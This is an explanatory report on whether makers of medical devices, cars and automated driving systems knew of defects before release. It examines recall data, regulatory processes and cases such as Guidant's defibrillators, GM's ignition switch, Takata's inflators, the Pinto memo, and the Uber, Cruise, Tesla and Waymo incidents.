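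Still, the 3,788 recalls in which the maker found the problem are evidence that device companies act on faults without an order, but much weaker evidence that they act quickly. A maker has 10 working days to report a recall that reduces a health risk, counted from the start of the recall rather than the discovery of the fault.

Most recalls do not show that the maker knew of the fault when it sold the device. One class III recall in GAO's report involved breathing circuits whose packaging listed the date of manufacture as the expiry date. In a class II recall, defective bags had let oxygen reach artificial joints, which can make the joints wear out sooner. Both look like mistakes the makers would have corrected if they had noticed them in the factory.

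Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Premarket Clinical Evidence Strength and Recalls of High-Risk Therapeutic Medical Devices*, followed 193 high-risk devices that the FDA approved from 2014 to 2023 and looked for recalls up to July 2025. They found serious recalls for 68 devices (35.2%) and class I recalls for 20 (10.4%). Craven (2026) summarizes the results in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*. The final shares will probably be higher, because the median recall came 2.6 years after approval and the newest devices had been on the market for less than two years.

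The researchers attributed 71.7% of the recalls to causes that arose before the device reached the market, most often its design. This figure doesn't show how many of the faults makers knew about in advance, because a design flaw can exist without anyone noticing it. The timing suggests that many went unnoticed. The main clinical studies behind these approvals followed patients for a median of six to nine months, too short to reveal a part that wears out in its third year.

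Class I recalls affected 23.3% of devices that support or sustain life, compared with 4.5% of other devices. The same fault does more harm in a machine that keeps someone alive, so the higher rate doesn't necessarily mean the makers of these devices are more careless. The researchers found few other features of a device or its clinical studies that predicted a serious recall, so even a careful regulator would struggle to identify faulty devices before sale.

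Complaints are better evidence that makers knew of a problem before a recall. Healio's *Premarket research not conducted for many CV devices* (2024) reports on an analysis by Claudia See and colleagues of 137 class I recalls of heart and blood vessel devices from 2013 to 2022. The devices had received between six and 54 safety complaints before the recalls began, so makers were usually selling them while complaints came in. But the recalls typically affected thousands of units, and six complaints among thousands of patients may describe six unrelated events. A complaint becomes a known failure mode once someone at the company works out what went wrong and writes it down, and complaint counts don't show when that happened.

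See and colleagues also found that only 19.1% of the recalled devices had been clinically tested before sale. Companies that don't run trials learn of many faults from their customers. They can truthfully say they didn't know about these faults at release, though they could perhaps have found out.

### New devices modeled on recalled ones

Few of these devices went through trials, because most US devices reach the market through a route called 510(k). The maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already authorized, called the predicate, and does not have to prove independently that the device is safe and effective. The predicate's maker may have recalled it, even in a Class I recall. In that case the older product's fault is public, and both the new maker and the FDA can look it up.

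*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) examines whether devices cleared in this way are more likely to have class I recalls of their own. The researchers identified 156 devices with class I recalls between 2017 and 2021 and could trace the predicates of 127. According to CEPR, a think tank critical of the FDA's oversight, 56 of those 127 devices (44.1%) had been cleared based on predicates that also had class I recalls.

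This share is high, but it covers only devices that were themselves recalled, so it doesn't measure the chance that a device modeled on a recalled one will fail. A recalled predicate also doesn't prove that the new maker copied the fault, because the maker may have corrected the faulty part and kept the rest of the design. The finding does show that a serious recall doesn't stop other companies from using the product as a model.

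### How managers decide on a recall

Regulators rarely order recalls, so managers usually decide whether to start one. Ujjal Mukherjee, who studies recall delays, says in a University of Illinois article that the FDA relies on firms to begin recalls and is more cooperative with device companies than other regulators are with makers of other consumer products. George Ball writes in The Conversation that this gives managers a great deal of discretion.

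Ball, Shah and Donohue (2018), in *The decision to recall*, studied how managers use that discretion. They randomly assigned participants to judge different versions of a situation and compared their decisions. According to Becker's Spine Review, the first participants were 167 managers at a Fortune 500 medical device company. The researchers then ran two more studies with 614 and 372 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The managers are the more relevant group because they included people who make recall decisions in their jobs.

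The managers were less likely to recall a device when a doctor could detect the defect. "Managers appear to trust physicians to screen out defects on behalf of the firm," Ball told Today's Medical Developments (2018), because they think patients are safer when a defect is detectable. The managers also often waited to recall a device until they understood the defect's root cause.

Both habits can be reasonable. If a surgeon will notice a bent instrument and throw it away, a recall may add little safety. A company that knows the cause of a fault can tell hospitals which units to return. Without knowing the cause, it may recall thousands of good devices or replace a faulty part with one that has the same fault. But doctors can only look for a defect if they know it exists, and finding the cause can take months, during which patients use the device. A company could warn doctors first and work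 out the cause later.

The participants responded to hypothetical situations, and all the managers worked for one company, so the experiment is better evidence of what sways managers than of how often companies delay recalls. It also deals with uncertainty about a fault, while in some of the worst cases the company understood the fault and had already corrected it in newer units.

### Guidant's defibrillators

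Guidant made implantable defibrillators, which monitor the heart and shock it if its rhythm becomes deadly. In some of them, current could jump between parts inside the device, causing a short circuit that prevented the shock. A patient whose defibrillator fails when a shock is needed can die within minutes, and the patient and doctor may have no warning of the fault.

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*, prosecutors alleged that Guidant learned in 2002 of short circuits in its Ventak Prizm 2 defibrillator and changed the design that November to correct them. In August 2003, they said, it falsely told the FDA that the changes did not affect the device's safety or effectiveness. By early 2004 the company had found similar short circuits in two other models, the Renewal 1 and 2. A patient in Spain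 died in July 2004 after a Renewal short-circuited, and Guidant then sent doctors new instructions, which it called a "Product Update". It did not notify the FDA of this correction, although the law required it to.

The U.S. Department of Justice later alleged, in *United States Files Suit Against Guidant and Boston Scientific*, that Guidant knew of the defect in the Prizm 2 by April 2002 and of the one in the Renewals by November 2003, and that it kept selling the remaining defective units after correcting each design. The company fully disclosed the problem in May 2005, after a reporter contacted it, and issued safety advisories in June, which the FDA classified as class I recalls. The Prizm 2 recall came about three years after Guidant allegedly learned of the defect and more than two and a half years after it redesigned the device.

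Outsiders helped expose the fault. Fierce Biotech's *Guidant charged for not reporting defibrillator problems* reports that two Minneapolis doctors raised concerns after one of their patients died when his defibrillator failed to revive him.

A maker can often defend selling a device with a rare fault by arguing that patients would be worse off without it. A defibrillator that fails once in thousands of uses still saves many lives. Guidant could have made that argument for the Prizm 2 before November 2002, but once corrected units were available, patients could get a better defibrillator from the same company, and the old stock offered them no additional benefit.

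The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Guidant had pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FDA about the Prizm 2 and failing to notify it of the correction to the Renewals. A court sentenced the company to a penalty of more than $296 million and three years' probation, according to the department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*. The government's claim that Guidant knowingly sold old, defective stock came from a separate civil suit, which the company settled for $30 million, according to Courthouse News. That claim is specific, but it remains an allegation.

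Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that Guidant's lawyer told the court the company had improved its compliance policies since 2005 and again after Boston Scientific bought it in 2006.

### The Medtronic pacemaker

In November 2015, Medtronic recalled a pacemaker for heart failure because its battery could fail without warning. The device sends timed pulses that help the heart's chambers beat together, and some patients depend on it for every heartbeat. Jay Sengupta of the Minneapolis Heart Institute Foundation and colleagues reviewed 90 patients who had received the pacemaker between 2003 and 2011. Medical Xpress' *Recall of pacemaker in November 2015 was delayed unnecessarily* (2019) reports that five of them fainted in 2015, before the recall, when defects in the battery or a wire connection stopped their pacemakers.

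The researchers also analyzed the manufacturer's reports to the FDA on returned pacemakers and concluded that the recall had been unnecessarily late. Their evidence that Medtronic could have acted sooner is weaker than the evidence against Guidant, because it comes from patients' records and failure reports rather than an investigation of the company's decisions. The researchers also judged the early failures already knowing their cause from the recall. Five patients out of 90 is a worrying number, but the patients all came from one center and had pacemakers at least four years old, so the rate among all users may have been quite different.

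Medtronic described its general approach, but not this case, to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). The company said that when its monitoring suggests a problem, staff promptly evaluate it, which may include a root cause investigation and internal tests, and Medtronic may then decide that a recall is necessary. This is a sensible way to avoid needless recalls, and it resembles the pattern Ball and colleagues observed, in which managers wait to understand a fault before they act on it.

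### Philips breathing machines

In June 2021, Philips recalled millions of breathing machines, including ventilators and the CPAP machines that keep a sleeper's airway open. The company had lined them with polyester polyurethane foam to reduce noise. The foam could break down, and patients could then breathe in particles and chemicals from it.

MassDevice reports that journalists at ProPublica and the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette traced the first complaints to 2010 and found that Philips had withheld the vast majority of the warnings from the FDA. A complaint about black dust in a machine doesn't establish its cause, but by 2015 some complaints were specifically about foam degradation, according to the FDA's *Inspectional Observations* (2021). Another Philips business introduced preventive maintenance after those complaints, but the FDA investigator noted that Philips Respironics, the unit that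 made the machines, had not documented any further investigation, risk analysis or design review in response.

According to NBC Chicago, the FDA's inspectors also counted at least 14 tests or assessments, the earliest from 2016, showing that staff were aware of concerns about the foam. Fierce Biotech's *'This is not a good situation'* reports, citing court documents, that a foam supplier's representative repeatedly wrote in emails from 2016 and 2018 that a different type, polyether foam, would be more resilient. By then, Philips had a documented fault and a possible replacement material, but it kept selling machines with the old foam.

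Philips told Fierce Biotech that there had been "limited complaints" in earlier years, which Respironics evaluated and addressed case by case. The company said its executive committee learned of the issue and its potential significance in early 2021 and then took adequate action. NBC Chicago reported that FDA inspectors found executive managers had known about the issue for more than a year before the recall. The two accounts may refer to different managers, since the executive committee runs the parent company and Respironics had its own managers.

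How long Philips knew about the fault before the recall therefore depends on whose knowledge is counted. The recall came about 11 years after the first complaints, about five years after the first tests and, by Philips's account, less than six months after the executive committee became aware of the problem. Even if the last figure is right, it's hardly reassuring, because staff in a large organization can know about a serious fault for years without the people who can stop sales being told about it or understanding how serious it is.

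The extent of the harm from the foam is still disputed. ProPublica reported in 2024 that the FDA had received 561 reports of deaths associated with the machines since 2021. These reports don't prove that the machines caused the deaths, and many people who use them are already ill. Philips has maintained that its tests, based on the worst-case release of chemicals, found no "appreciable harm" to patients. Emails obtained by ProPublica show that the FDA repeatedly rejected the company's safety claims.

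In 2024, Philips agreed in a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement, to stop selling new sleep apnea machines in the US. According to Philips (2026), repairs of the recalled ventilators were still under way in May 2026, almost five years after the recall began.

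## What do car recalls show about known defects?

Car and parts makers recall tens of millions of vehicles and pieces of equipment in the US each year, but the totals don't show how many of the defects the companies knew about before sale. Research on recall timing suggests that some companies wait longer than necessary. The clearest evidence that companies knew about defects before sale comes from two criminal cases. General Motors (GM) approved an ignition switch that had failed its tests, and the airbag supplier Takata gave car makers false test results. The Ford Pinto memo is much weaker evidence than most accounts suggest.

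### How a recall begins

A US car maker must tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. The company makes this determination itself, so the deadline does little to hurry a company that is still deciding. At GM, the decision could take several steps, according to the statement of facts that the company admitted in a 2015 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice. Investigating engineers first studied the problem and presented it at a weekly review meeting. One committee then gathered the information needed for a recall, a second made a recommendation, and a third, made up of three vice presidents, decided. No GM employee could report a safety defect to NHTSA without the third committee's decision.

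Missing the deadline is not itself a crime. To bring criminal charges, prosecutors have to show that the company also broke another federal law, for example by deceiving the regulator. In GM's case, they counted the delay from when some of its staff knew of the danger, long before the vice presidents voted.

NHTSA can also force a recall. To do so, its lawyers say, it must show that the defect is severe and either show that it is frequent or identify its cause (U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns*, 2015). NHTSA's defects office preferred to open investigations that were likely to end in a recall, and about 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 did. It had few people to find such cases. In 2014, one employee did the initial review of about 330 consumer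 complaints a day and set aside roughly 90% of them.

Car makers also have to send NHTSA injury claims and technical reports. But Scovel (2015) told the Senate in *NHTSA's Efforts To Identify Safety-Related Vehicle Defects* that the agency had never used its power to inspect the records behind them. The head of the defects office said it relied on an "honor system". The office's staff reported that some makers wrote "strange odor" to avoid the word "fire".

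NHTSA recorded slightly fewer recalls in 2025 than in 2024. Its totals cover vehicles, tires, child seats and other equipment, and include a few recalls of automated driving systems.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All recalls | 1,073 | 997 |
| Recalls for a safety defect | 800 | 727 |
| Recalls for breaking a safety standard | 273 | 270 |
| Vehicles and items recalled | 35.0 million | 31.3 million |
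| Recalls that NHTSA influenced | 47 (4%) | 123 (12%) |
| Vehicles and items in those recalls | 9.6 million (27%) | 15.8 million (50%) |

Manufacturers begin most recalls without pressure from the regulator, NHTSA, but in 2025 the recalls that NHTSA influenced covered half of the recalled vehicles and equipment. Companies may be more reluctant to start large, expensive recalls, or NHTSA may concentrate on defects that affect many people.

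None of these figures measures concealment. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) describes a recalled defect as one that "eluded quality control processes". That is probably true of most recalled defects, but the GM switch had failed its tests before GM sold any cars with it.

Some defective cars stay on the road after a recall. Among recalls that began between 2012 and 2022 and had run for at least five quarters, makers had repaired an average of about 66% of the vehicles. US law bans the sale of new cars with open recalls but allows the sale of used ones.

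### Does delay mean concealment?

Meike Eilert, Satish Jayachandran and colleagues examined 381 investigations of cars from 1999 to 2012 and found that the more severe the problem, the longer the company took to recall the car after the investigation opened. They also found that brands with better reputations recalled faster, and that share prices fell further the longer a company waited, according to Vath (2017), in *Moore School research finds more severe product issues typically delay recalls*.

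Jayachandran suggests that severe problems take longer because nobody wants to admit to them, which slows the flow of information inside the company, and because engineers need more time to find the cause and make sure that the repair removes it. Both explanations predict the same delay, so the main result doesn't distinguish between them. The effect of reputation fits the first explanation slightly better, since a good reputation doesn't make a fault easier to diagnose, though reputable makers may also have better engineers.

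The fall in share prices suggests that waiting is bad for the company too, but the comparison covers only companies that ended up recalling their cars. A manager who waits may hope that nobody will ever discover the defect and that the share price won't fall, and the study can't show how often that works.

Other timing patterns are just as ambiguous. Among recalls by the six largest sellers of passenger cars in the US from 2000 to 2012, the time from discovery to recall was longer for design flaws than for manufacturing flaws, and longer when more models were involved. Careful investigation could explain both results, because these cases are more complicated. The time was also longer when the first report came from outside the company. Companies may resist bad news from outsiders, or outsiders may describe faults less precisely than engineers do.

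In *Hiding in the Herd*, Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues provide stronger evidence that something other than engineering affects the date of a recall. They examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years and found that companies announced 73% of them in clusters, with one recall setting off others soon afterwards. Share prices fell more after the first recall in a cluster than after later ones, so a company with a defect to announce can gain by waiting for a competitor to go first.

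Some clusters of recalls have innocent causes. Two car makers that buy the same faulty part may learn of it in the same week, and one company's recall may lead engineers at another to check their own cars. It would be easier to identify these cases if the regulator knew when each company learned of its defect. Wowak and colleagues contrast NHTSA with the FDA, which requires companies to report when they became aware of a defect but usually doesn't publish that date.

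A company's actions during a delay are better evidence of whether it was hiding a defect or investigating it than the delay alone, which can't show either. Engineers who are still looking for a cause run tests and keep records. Concealment is more likely if staff keep the problem out of the usual records or keep waiting after they find the cause. GM's staff did some of both, and prosecutors obtained enough of the company's internal documents to date each step.

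### The General Motors ignition switch

An ignition switch needs enough resistance to hold the key where the driver leaves it. GM required at least 15 newton-centimeters of torque to turn its new switch from "Run" to "Accessory". According to the facts GM admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice, the supplier tested an early version in 2001 and early 2002 and repeatedly rated it "Not OK" because it turned too easily. The supplier warned that correcting it could cause delay, raise costs and put pressure on other parts of the switch. The GM engineer in charge wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and told the supplier to carry on. GM put the switch into the Saturn Ion, which went on sale in 2002, and later into the Chevrolet Cobalt and other small cars.

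GM had documented and reproduced the ignition switch fault before release, but it didn't clearly understand the danger. If the key slipped out of "Run" on the road, the engine stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the module that controls the airbags shut down. Some GM employees understood by 2001 that airbags would not work in a car without power, but the engineers dealing with the switch were not thinking about airbags.

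The switch engineer was also busy with a different fault, which stopped cars from starting. He and his colleagues concentrated on it and paid too little attention to engines that cut out while the car was moving, according to Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect*.

By 2005, managers knew about the stalling as well. Customers, journalists and GM's test drivers had experienced it, and two safety executives found that they could turn off a Cobalt by touching the key with a knee. GM's engineers nevertheless decided that this was not a safety problem. NHTSA had agreed with GM that stalling was not always a safety defect, which gave the engineers some support. But after that decision, they treated the repair as an ordinary business expense. They rejected several remedies, saying that none was "an acceptable business case". One was a change to the head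 of the key that would have reduced the leverage of a heavy key ring for less than a dollar a car. The manager responsible for the Cobalt's performance argued that GM should fix the problem whatever it cost, because drivers could suddenly lose power steering and brakes, but his colleagues disagreed.

GM instead sent dealers a bulletin about a key insert to give to customers who complained. Only about 430 customers received the insert. The manager who oversaw the bulletin left out the word "stall" so that it would not attract NHTSA's attention. This is evidence of concealment in 2005, although he and his colleagues had decided that the problem was not dangerous.

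In April 2006, the switch engineer approved a stronger switch for new cars but kept the old part number. GM's normal practice was to assign a new number, as it had when it fixed the starting problem. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the unchanged number for years kept GM's investigators from learning what had happened, and that the engineer said he did not remember authorizing the change. Other engineers knew about the change, and one recorded it in an internal note in 2007, but the people who later investigated the airbags did not know about it.

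From 2007, another GM engineer tracked Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. The cars' data recorders often showed the ignition in "Accessory" or "Off". In July 2011, GM lawyers handling claims from these crashes arranged a meeting to get the safety investigators to look into the pattern, but the investigation made little progress for months. In the spring of 2012, engineers visiting a salvage yard noticed how easily the key turned in a wrecked Cobalt, and measured the force with a fish-weighing scale from a bait shop. They confirmed the finding with proper equipment on May 22. Most of the switches they tested from model years 2003 to 2007 were below specification.

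Poor investigation explains much of the delay up to this point, but it's a weaker explanation for the next 20 months. GM's safety director and a senior safety attorney knew by then that the switch could disable the airbags, but the company did not notify NHTSA until February 7, 2014. Meanwhile, staff discussed how to make an affordable repair, whether they would have enough parts, and how to explain why newer cars were unaffected. These were real problems, because owners can do little with a recall notice if there are no parts, but GM could have warned drivers about the airbags while it prepared the repair.

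GM also admitted that some of its employees had kept the matter outside the normal recall process. In November 2013, these employees showed NHTSA figures that put GM's average time from identifying a problem to carrying out a recall at 84 days in 2012. Between the spring of 2012 and the spring of 2013, dealers sold about 800 used cars with the defective switch. GM had certified these cars as safe, including their ignition systems, and had not told the dealers about the danger.

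GM's own investigation was more lenient. The company hired Anton Valukas, chairman of one of its outside law firms, who found that top officials, including chief executive Mary Barra, knew few details about the switch, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released* reports that he blamed ignorance and slow committees and found no deliberate cover-up. Barra said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety for cost, according to DBusiness' *GM Receives 'Brutally Tough' and 'Deeply Troubling' Report*. Her claim can be true only in the narrow sense that the engineers who turned down the cheap repairs didn't believe they were deciding about safety.

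The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, told Valukas that his report amounted to a defense against criminal charges and omitted material showing that GM's highest managers regarded engine stalling as a safety defect. GM's later admissions are better evidence than either side's argument, because the company had reason to admit as little as possible. The admissions show that the safety director and the safety attorney knew of the danger, but not that the chief executive did.

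NHTSA had many of the same clues. The Inspector General found that the agency had received data on the defect as early as 2003. In 2007, GM sent the agency a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash. The trooper explained that the key had probably slipped to "Accessory" and prevented the airbags from deploying. GM had categorized the crash as involving none of the car systems on NHTSA's list. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither noted the explanation.

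That September, another employee proposed an investigation of airbag failures in the Cobalt and Ion, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November. Its members thought the airbags had not deployed because the cars had left the road and the drivers had not worn seatbelts. The Inspector General attributed this view to a poor understanding of airbags. NHTSA told the employee to keep monitoring the problem, but nobody took over when that person left in 2008. The agency had the trooper's explanation in its files for almost seven years without understanding it.

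Death counts differ by source. GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have contributed to the front airbags failing. Its compensation fund had approved 114 death claims by June 2015, and IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) put the total at 124 that September. GM agreed to pay $900 million. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan US Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from NHTSA, but agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after three years if it kept to the terms.

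### Takata's airbag inflators

The Japanese company Takata supplied airbags to many of the world's car makers. An airbag inflator is a metal canister containing propellant, which burns to fill the bag with gas. Takata used ammonium nitrate as the propellant, which can break down after years of heat and humidity and then burn too fast. The canister may then burst and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. Ruptured inflators have killed more than two dozen people in the US.

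When Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017, it admitted that it had known since about 2000 that some of its inflators did not meet car makers' specifications, and that some had ruptured in tests. It persuaded car makers to buy them by sending false test reports. Its executives kept withholding the true results after inflators began injuring and killing people. The company agreed to pay $1 billion in penalties and compensation.

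Someone who rewrites a failed test result knows that the product failed and expects the customer to object, so careful investigation can't explain Takata's conduct. The case also complicates any count of known defects. Takata had seen its inflators fail, but it didn't sell the cars, so a survey of what car makers knew before release could miss the defect.

NHTSA calls the Takata recall the largest and most complicated in US history. It was based on a finding that the vehicle safety law had been broken and on a November 2015 consent order, so it is not a good example of a manufacturer showing restraint. Up to 30% of the vehicles could not be reached, for reasons such as having been scrapped or exported.

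### The Ford Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, is the best-known example of a company supposedly deciding that letting people die was cheaper than fixing a defect. Its fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit the Pinto from behind. Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977) reported that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness before production. The magazine blamed Ford's eight-year delay in making improvements on an internal cost-benefit analysis that assigned a dollar value to human life.

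Teaching material from AGSM, an Australian business school, reproduces the cost-benefit calculation. The estimated benefit of preventing the fires was about $49.5 million, from avoiding 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each. The estimated cost was $137.5 million, or $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks. According to this account, Ford compared the two totals and left the Pinto as it was.

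The memo's calculation covered 12.5 million vehicles, including trucks, which casts doubt on the claim that it was about the Pinto. Mother Jones put the number of Pintos on the road at just over two million. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz found that the memo concerned American vehicles in general, according to Overlawyered, a blog critical of lawsuits. WardsAuto, a trade publication, adds that the memo dealt with rollovers, not rear-end crashes, and did not discuss the cost of lawsuits. Ford wrote it for federal regulators and put a value on human life because the regulators did so. Both publications have their own sympathies, but the number of vehicles supports their account.

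Without the memo, there is much less reason to think that Ford's managers formally weighed the deaths of Pinto drivers against the cost of a repair. The reported crash tests are still evidence that Ford knew of the weakness before release, and Schwartz's figures suggest that the weakness was real. The writer Malcolm Gladwell gives the figures for 1975 and 1976 in a passage quoted on Slashdot. Pintos made up 1.9% of all cars and were involved in 1.9% of fatal fires, so they were no worse than average overall. But they accounted for 4.1% of deaths from fires in rear-end collisions, about twice their share of cars. Only about 15% of fatal fires came from such collisions, so the weakness hardly affected the overall figure.

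Juries reached different verdicts on Ford's conduct. In 1978, a California jury awarded $127.8 million in damages over one Pinto fire, which the trial judge later cut sharply. Another jury acquitted Ford of criminal charges over a 1978 crash in Indiana in which three young women burned to death.

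## Were machine-learning products deployed with known weaknesses?

Yes, and in one sense all of them were, because every machine-learning product makes some errors and its developer usually measures them before release. Counting known errors is therefore less useful than asking whether an error was serious, whether the developer could have avoided it, and whether the people exposed to it were told. The best evidence comes from automated driving. Uber chose to limit its test car's braking before a fatal crash, while the best-documented weaknesses at Cruise, Tesla and Waymo were discovered after their products were on the road.

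### What "known defect" means in a learned system

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a bug to a few lines of code and correct them. A machine-learning system gets its behavior from examples, so its faults usually appear as a rate of errors on a certain kind of input. Suppose a camera system misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 50 at night. Retraining it on more night scenes may lower the night rate but won't bring it to zero, and could make the system worse at something else.

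An average error rate can hide such a weakness. If 5% of the pedestrians in this invented example appear at night, the system misses about one in 500 overall (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.002). A developer who measures only that average won't know that the system fails 20 times as often in the dark, which testing night scenes separately would reveal.

Developers also choose which errors to accept. A car that brakes at every shape that might be a person will hit fewer people, but it will often stop unnecessarily and may be struck from behind. Making the car less sensitive reduces false alarms, but it then fails to detect more people.

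The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported on the Uber crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It expects an automated driving system to contain errors during development, so it holds that developers who test one on public roads must anticipate its failures and provide several layers of protection.

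### Uber's test car

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The car was a prototype with an Uber operator at the wheel, so the test was closer to internal use than to a product release, but it exposed everyone on the road to the car's faults.

According to the NTSB, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while traveling at about 44 miles per hour. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and with each switch it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber's design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

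The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, without alerting the operator, because the company worried about false alarms. The car covered almost 19 meters in that second. After the delay, the software could apply the maximum braking Uber permitted, but only if this would prevent the crash completely. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit Herzberg at about 39 miles per hour.

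The car, a Volvo, had its own collision warning and emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's emergency braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

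Uber knew about the braking limits before the crash because it had chosen them. It also knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks, because it trained its operators for this. It is less clear whether anyone had noticed that the system would discard a pedestrian's recorded path when it changed the pedestrian's label.

At least part of the weakness was avoidable. When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's safety systems could stay on. It had also made the software keep an object's history and allow for jaywalkers. Uber told investigators that the new software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Uber made that estimate knowing which crash the software had to prevent, but changing the radar frequency would have been a sensible precaution even before the crash.

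Uber had accepted the software's limits on the assumption that the operator would be paying attention. The operator, Uber's main safeguard, was looking down toward her phone until about a second before the crash, and had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving looking down. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Less than five months before the crash, Fortune reported, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. This made it easier for the remaining operator to stop paying attention.

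### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was running driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023. That November, The Intercept reported on internal documents in which Cruise's staff warned that its cars might not take extra care around children. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it with a side mirror. One memo described running fewer driverless cars during the day to avoid meeting children, which would count as partial restraint.

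Cruise replied that children were its highest safety priority and that its cars had not hit any. It said it had estimated one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles, and had since improved on that. Its driverless cars had covered only a few million miles, too few to confirm or refute the estimate. The reported documents date from when the cars were already in service, so they are evidence of what Cruise knew during deployment.

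The official findings on Cruise concern a different failure. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the next month to change this behavior. There is no sign that Cruise knew of the fault before the crash, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report on the crash, which left out the dragging.

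Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended in September 2017 that Tesla and other makers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect inattentive drivers. Autopilot had been in use since 2015. In 2020 the board complained that five other makers had responded and Tesla had not.

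In April 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her companion. The driver had been reaching for his phone and had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal and argued that no car at the time could have prevented the crash.

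The board's recommendation is better evidence than the verdict of what Tesla knew. The board issued it 19 months before the Key Largo crash, and it described the general problem of drivers who stop paying attention on roads the system was not built for. The jurors already knew the outcome when they judged Tesla.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's school bus fault has the best-documented dates of the four cases because the company had to give the regulator a chronology. US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such a bus and then drove on.

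NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, traces the fault to a software release dated August 20. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release improved how the software predicted what other road users would do, but it also made this previously harmless feature dangerous, because the software sometimes determined that the car was in a bus's way and should move.

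| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of Waymo's driverless cars receive the new software |
| September 22 | First known case of a car driving on past a school bus because of the fault |
| October 17 | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee approves a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| November 5–17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
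| December 2 | Waymo's Safety Board decides to conduct a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's recall came 71 days after the first known case and 46 days after the investigation opened. Both intervals are far shorter than General Motors' delay over its ignition switch. Waymo had the advantage that it owned all the cars and could change their software remotely. It had finished installing the fix 15 days before it decided on a recall, so the recall took no cars off the road.

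Waymo says it learned of the fault only after release, but it kept its cars running near schools while it prepared the fix. Officials in Austin, Texas, asked it to stop driving during the hours when children were boarding and leaving school buses. On November 24, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo declined to suspend service and said its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers. A pause of a few hours a day would have been a modest restriction, and it would have protected children if the fix turned out to be incomplete.

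Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by then. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five of them came after a November 5 letter in which Waymo reassured the district about its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the fix, which Waymo did not finish installing until November 17. The district's count reached 24 by mid-January, according to Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Violations had continued, though less often, over a period that included the school holidays.

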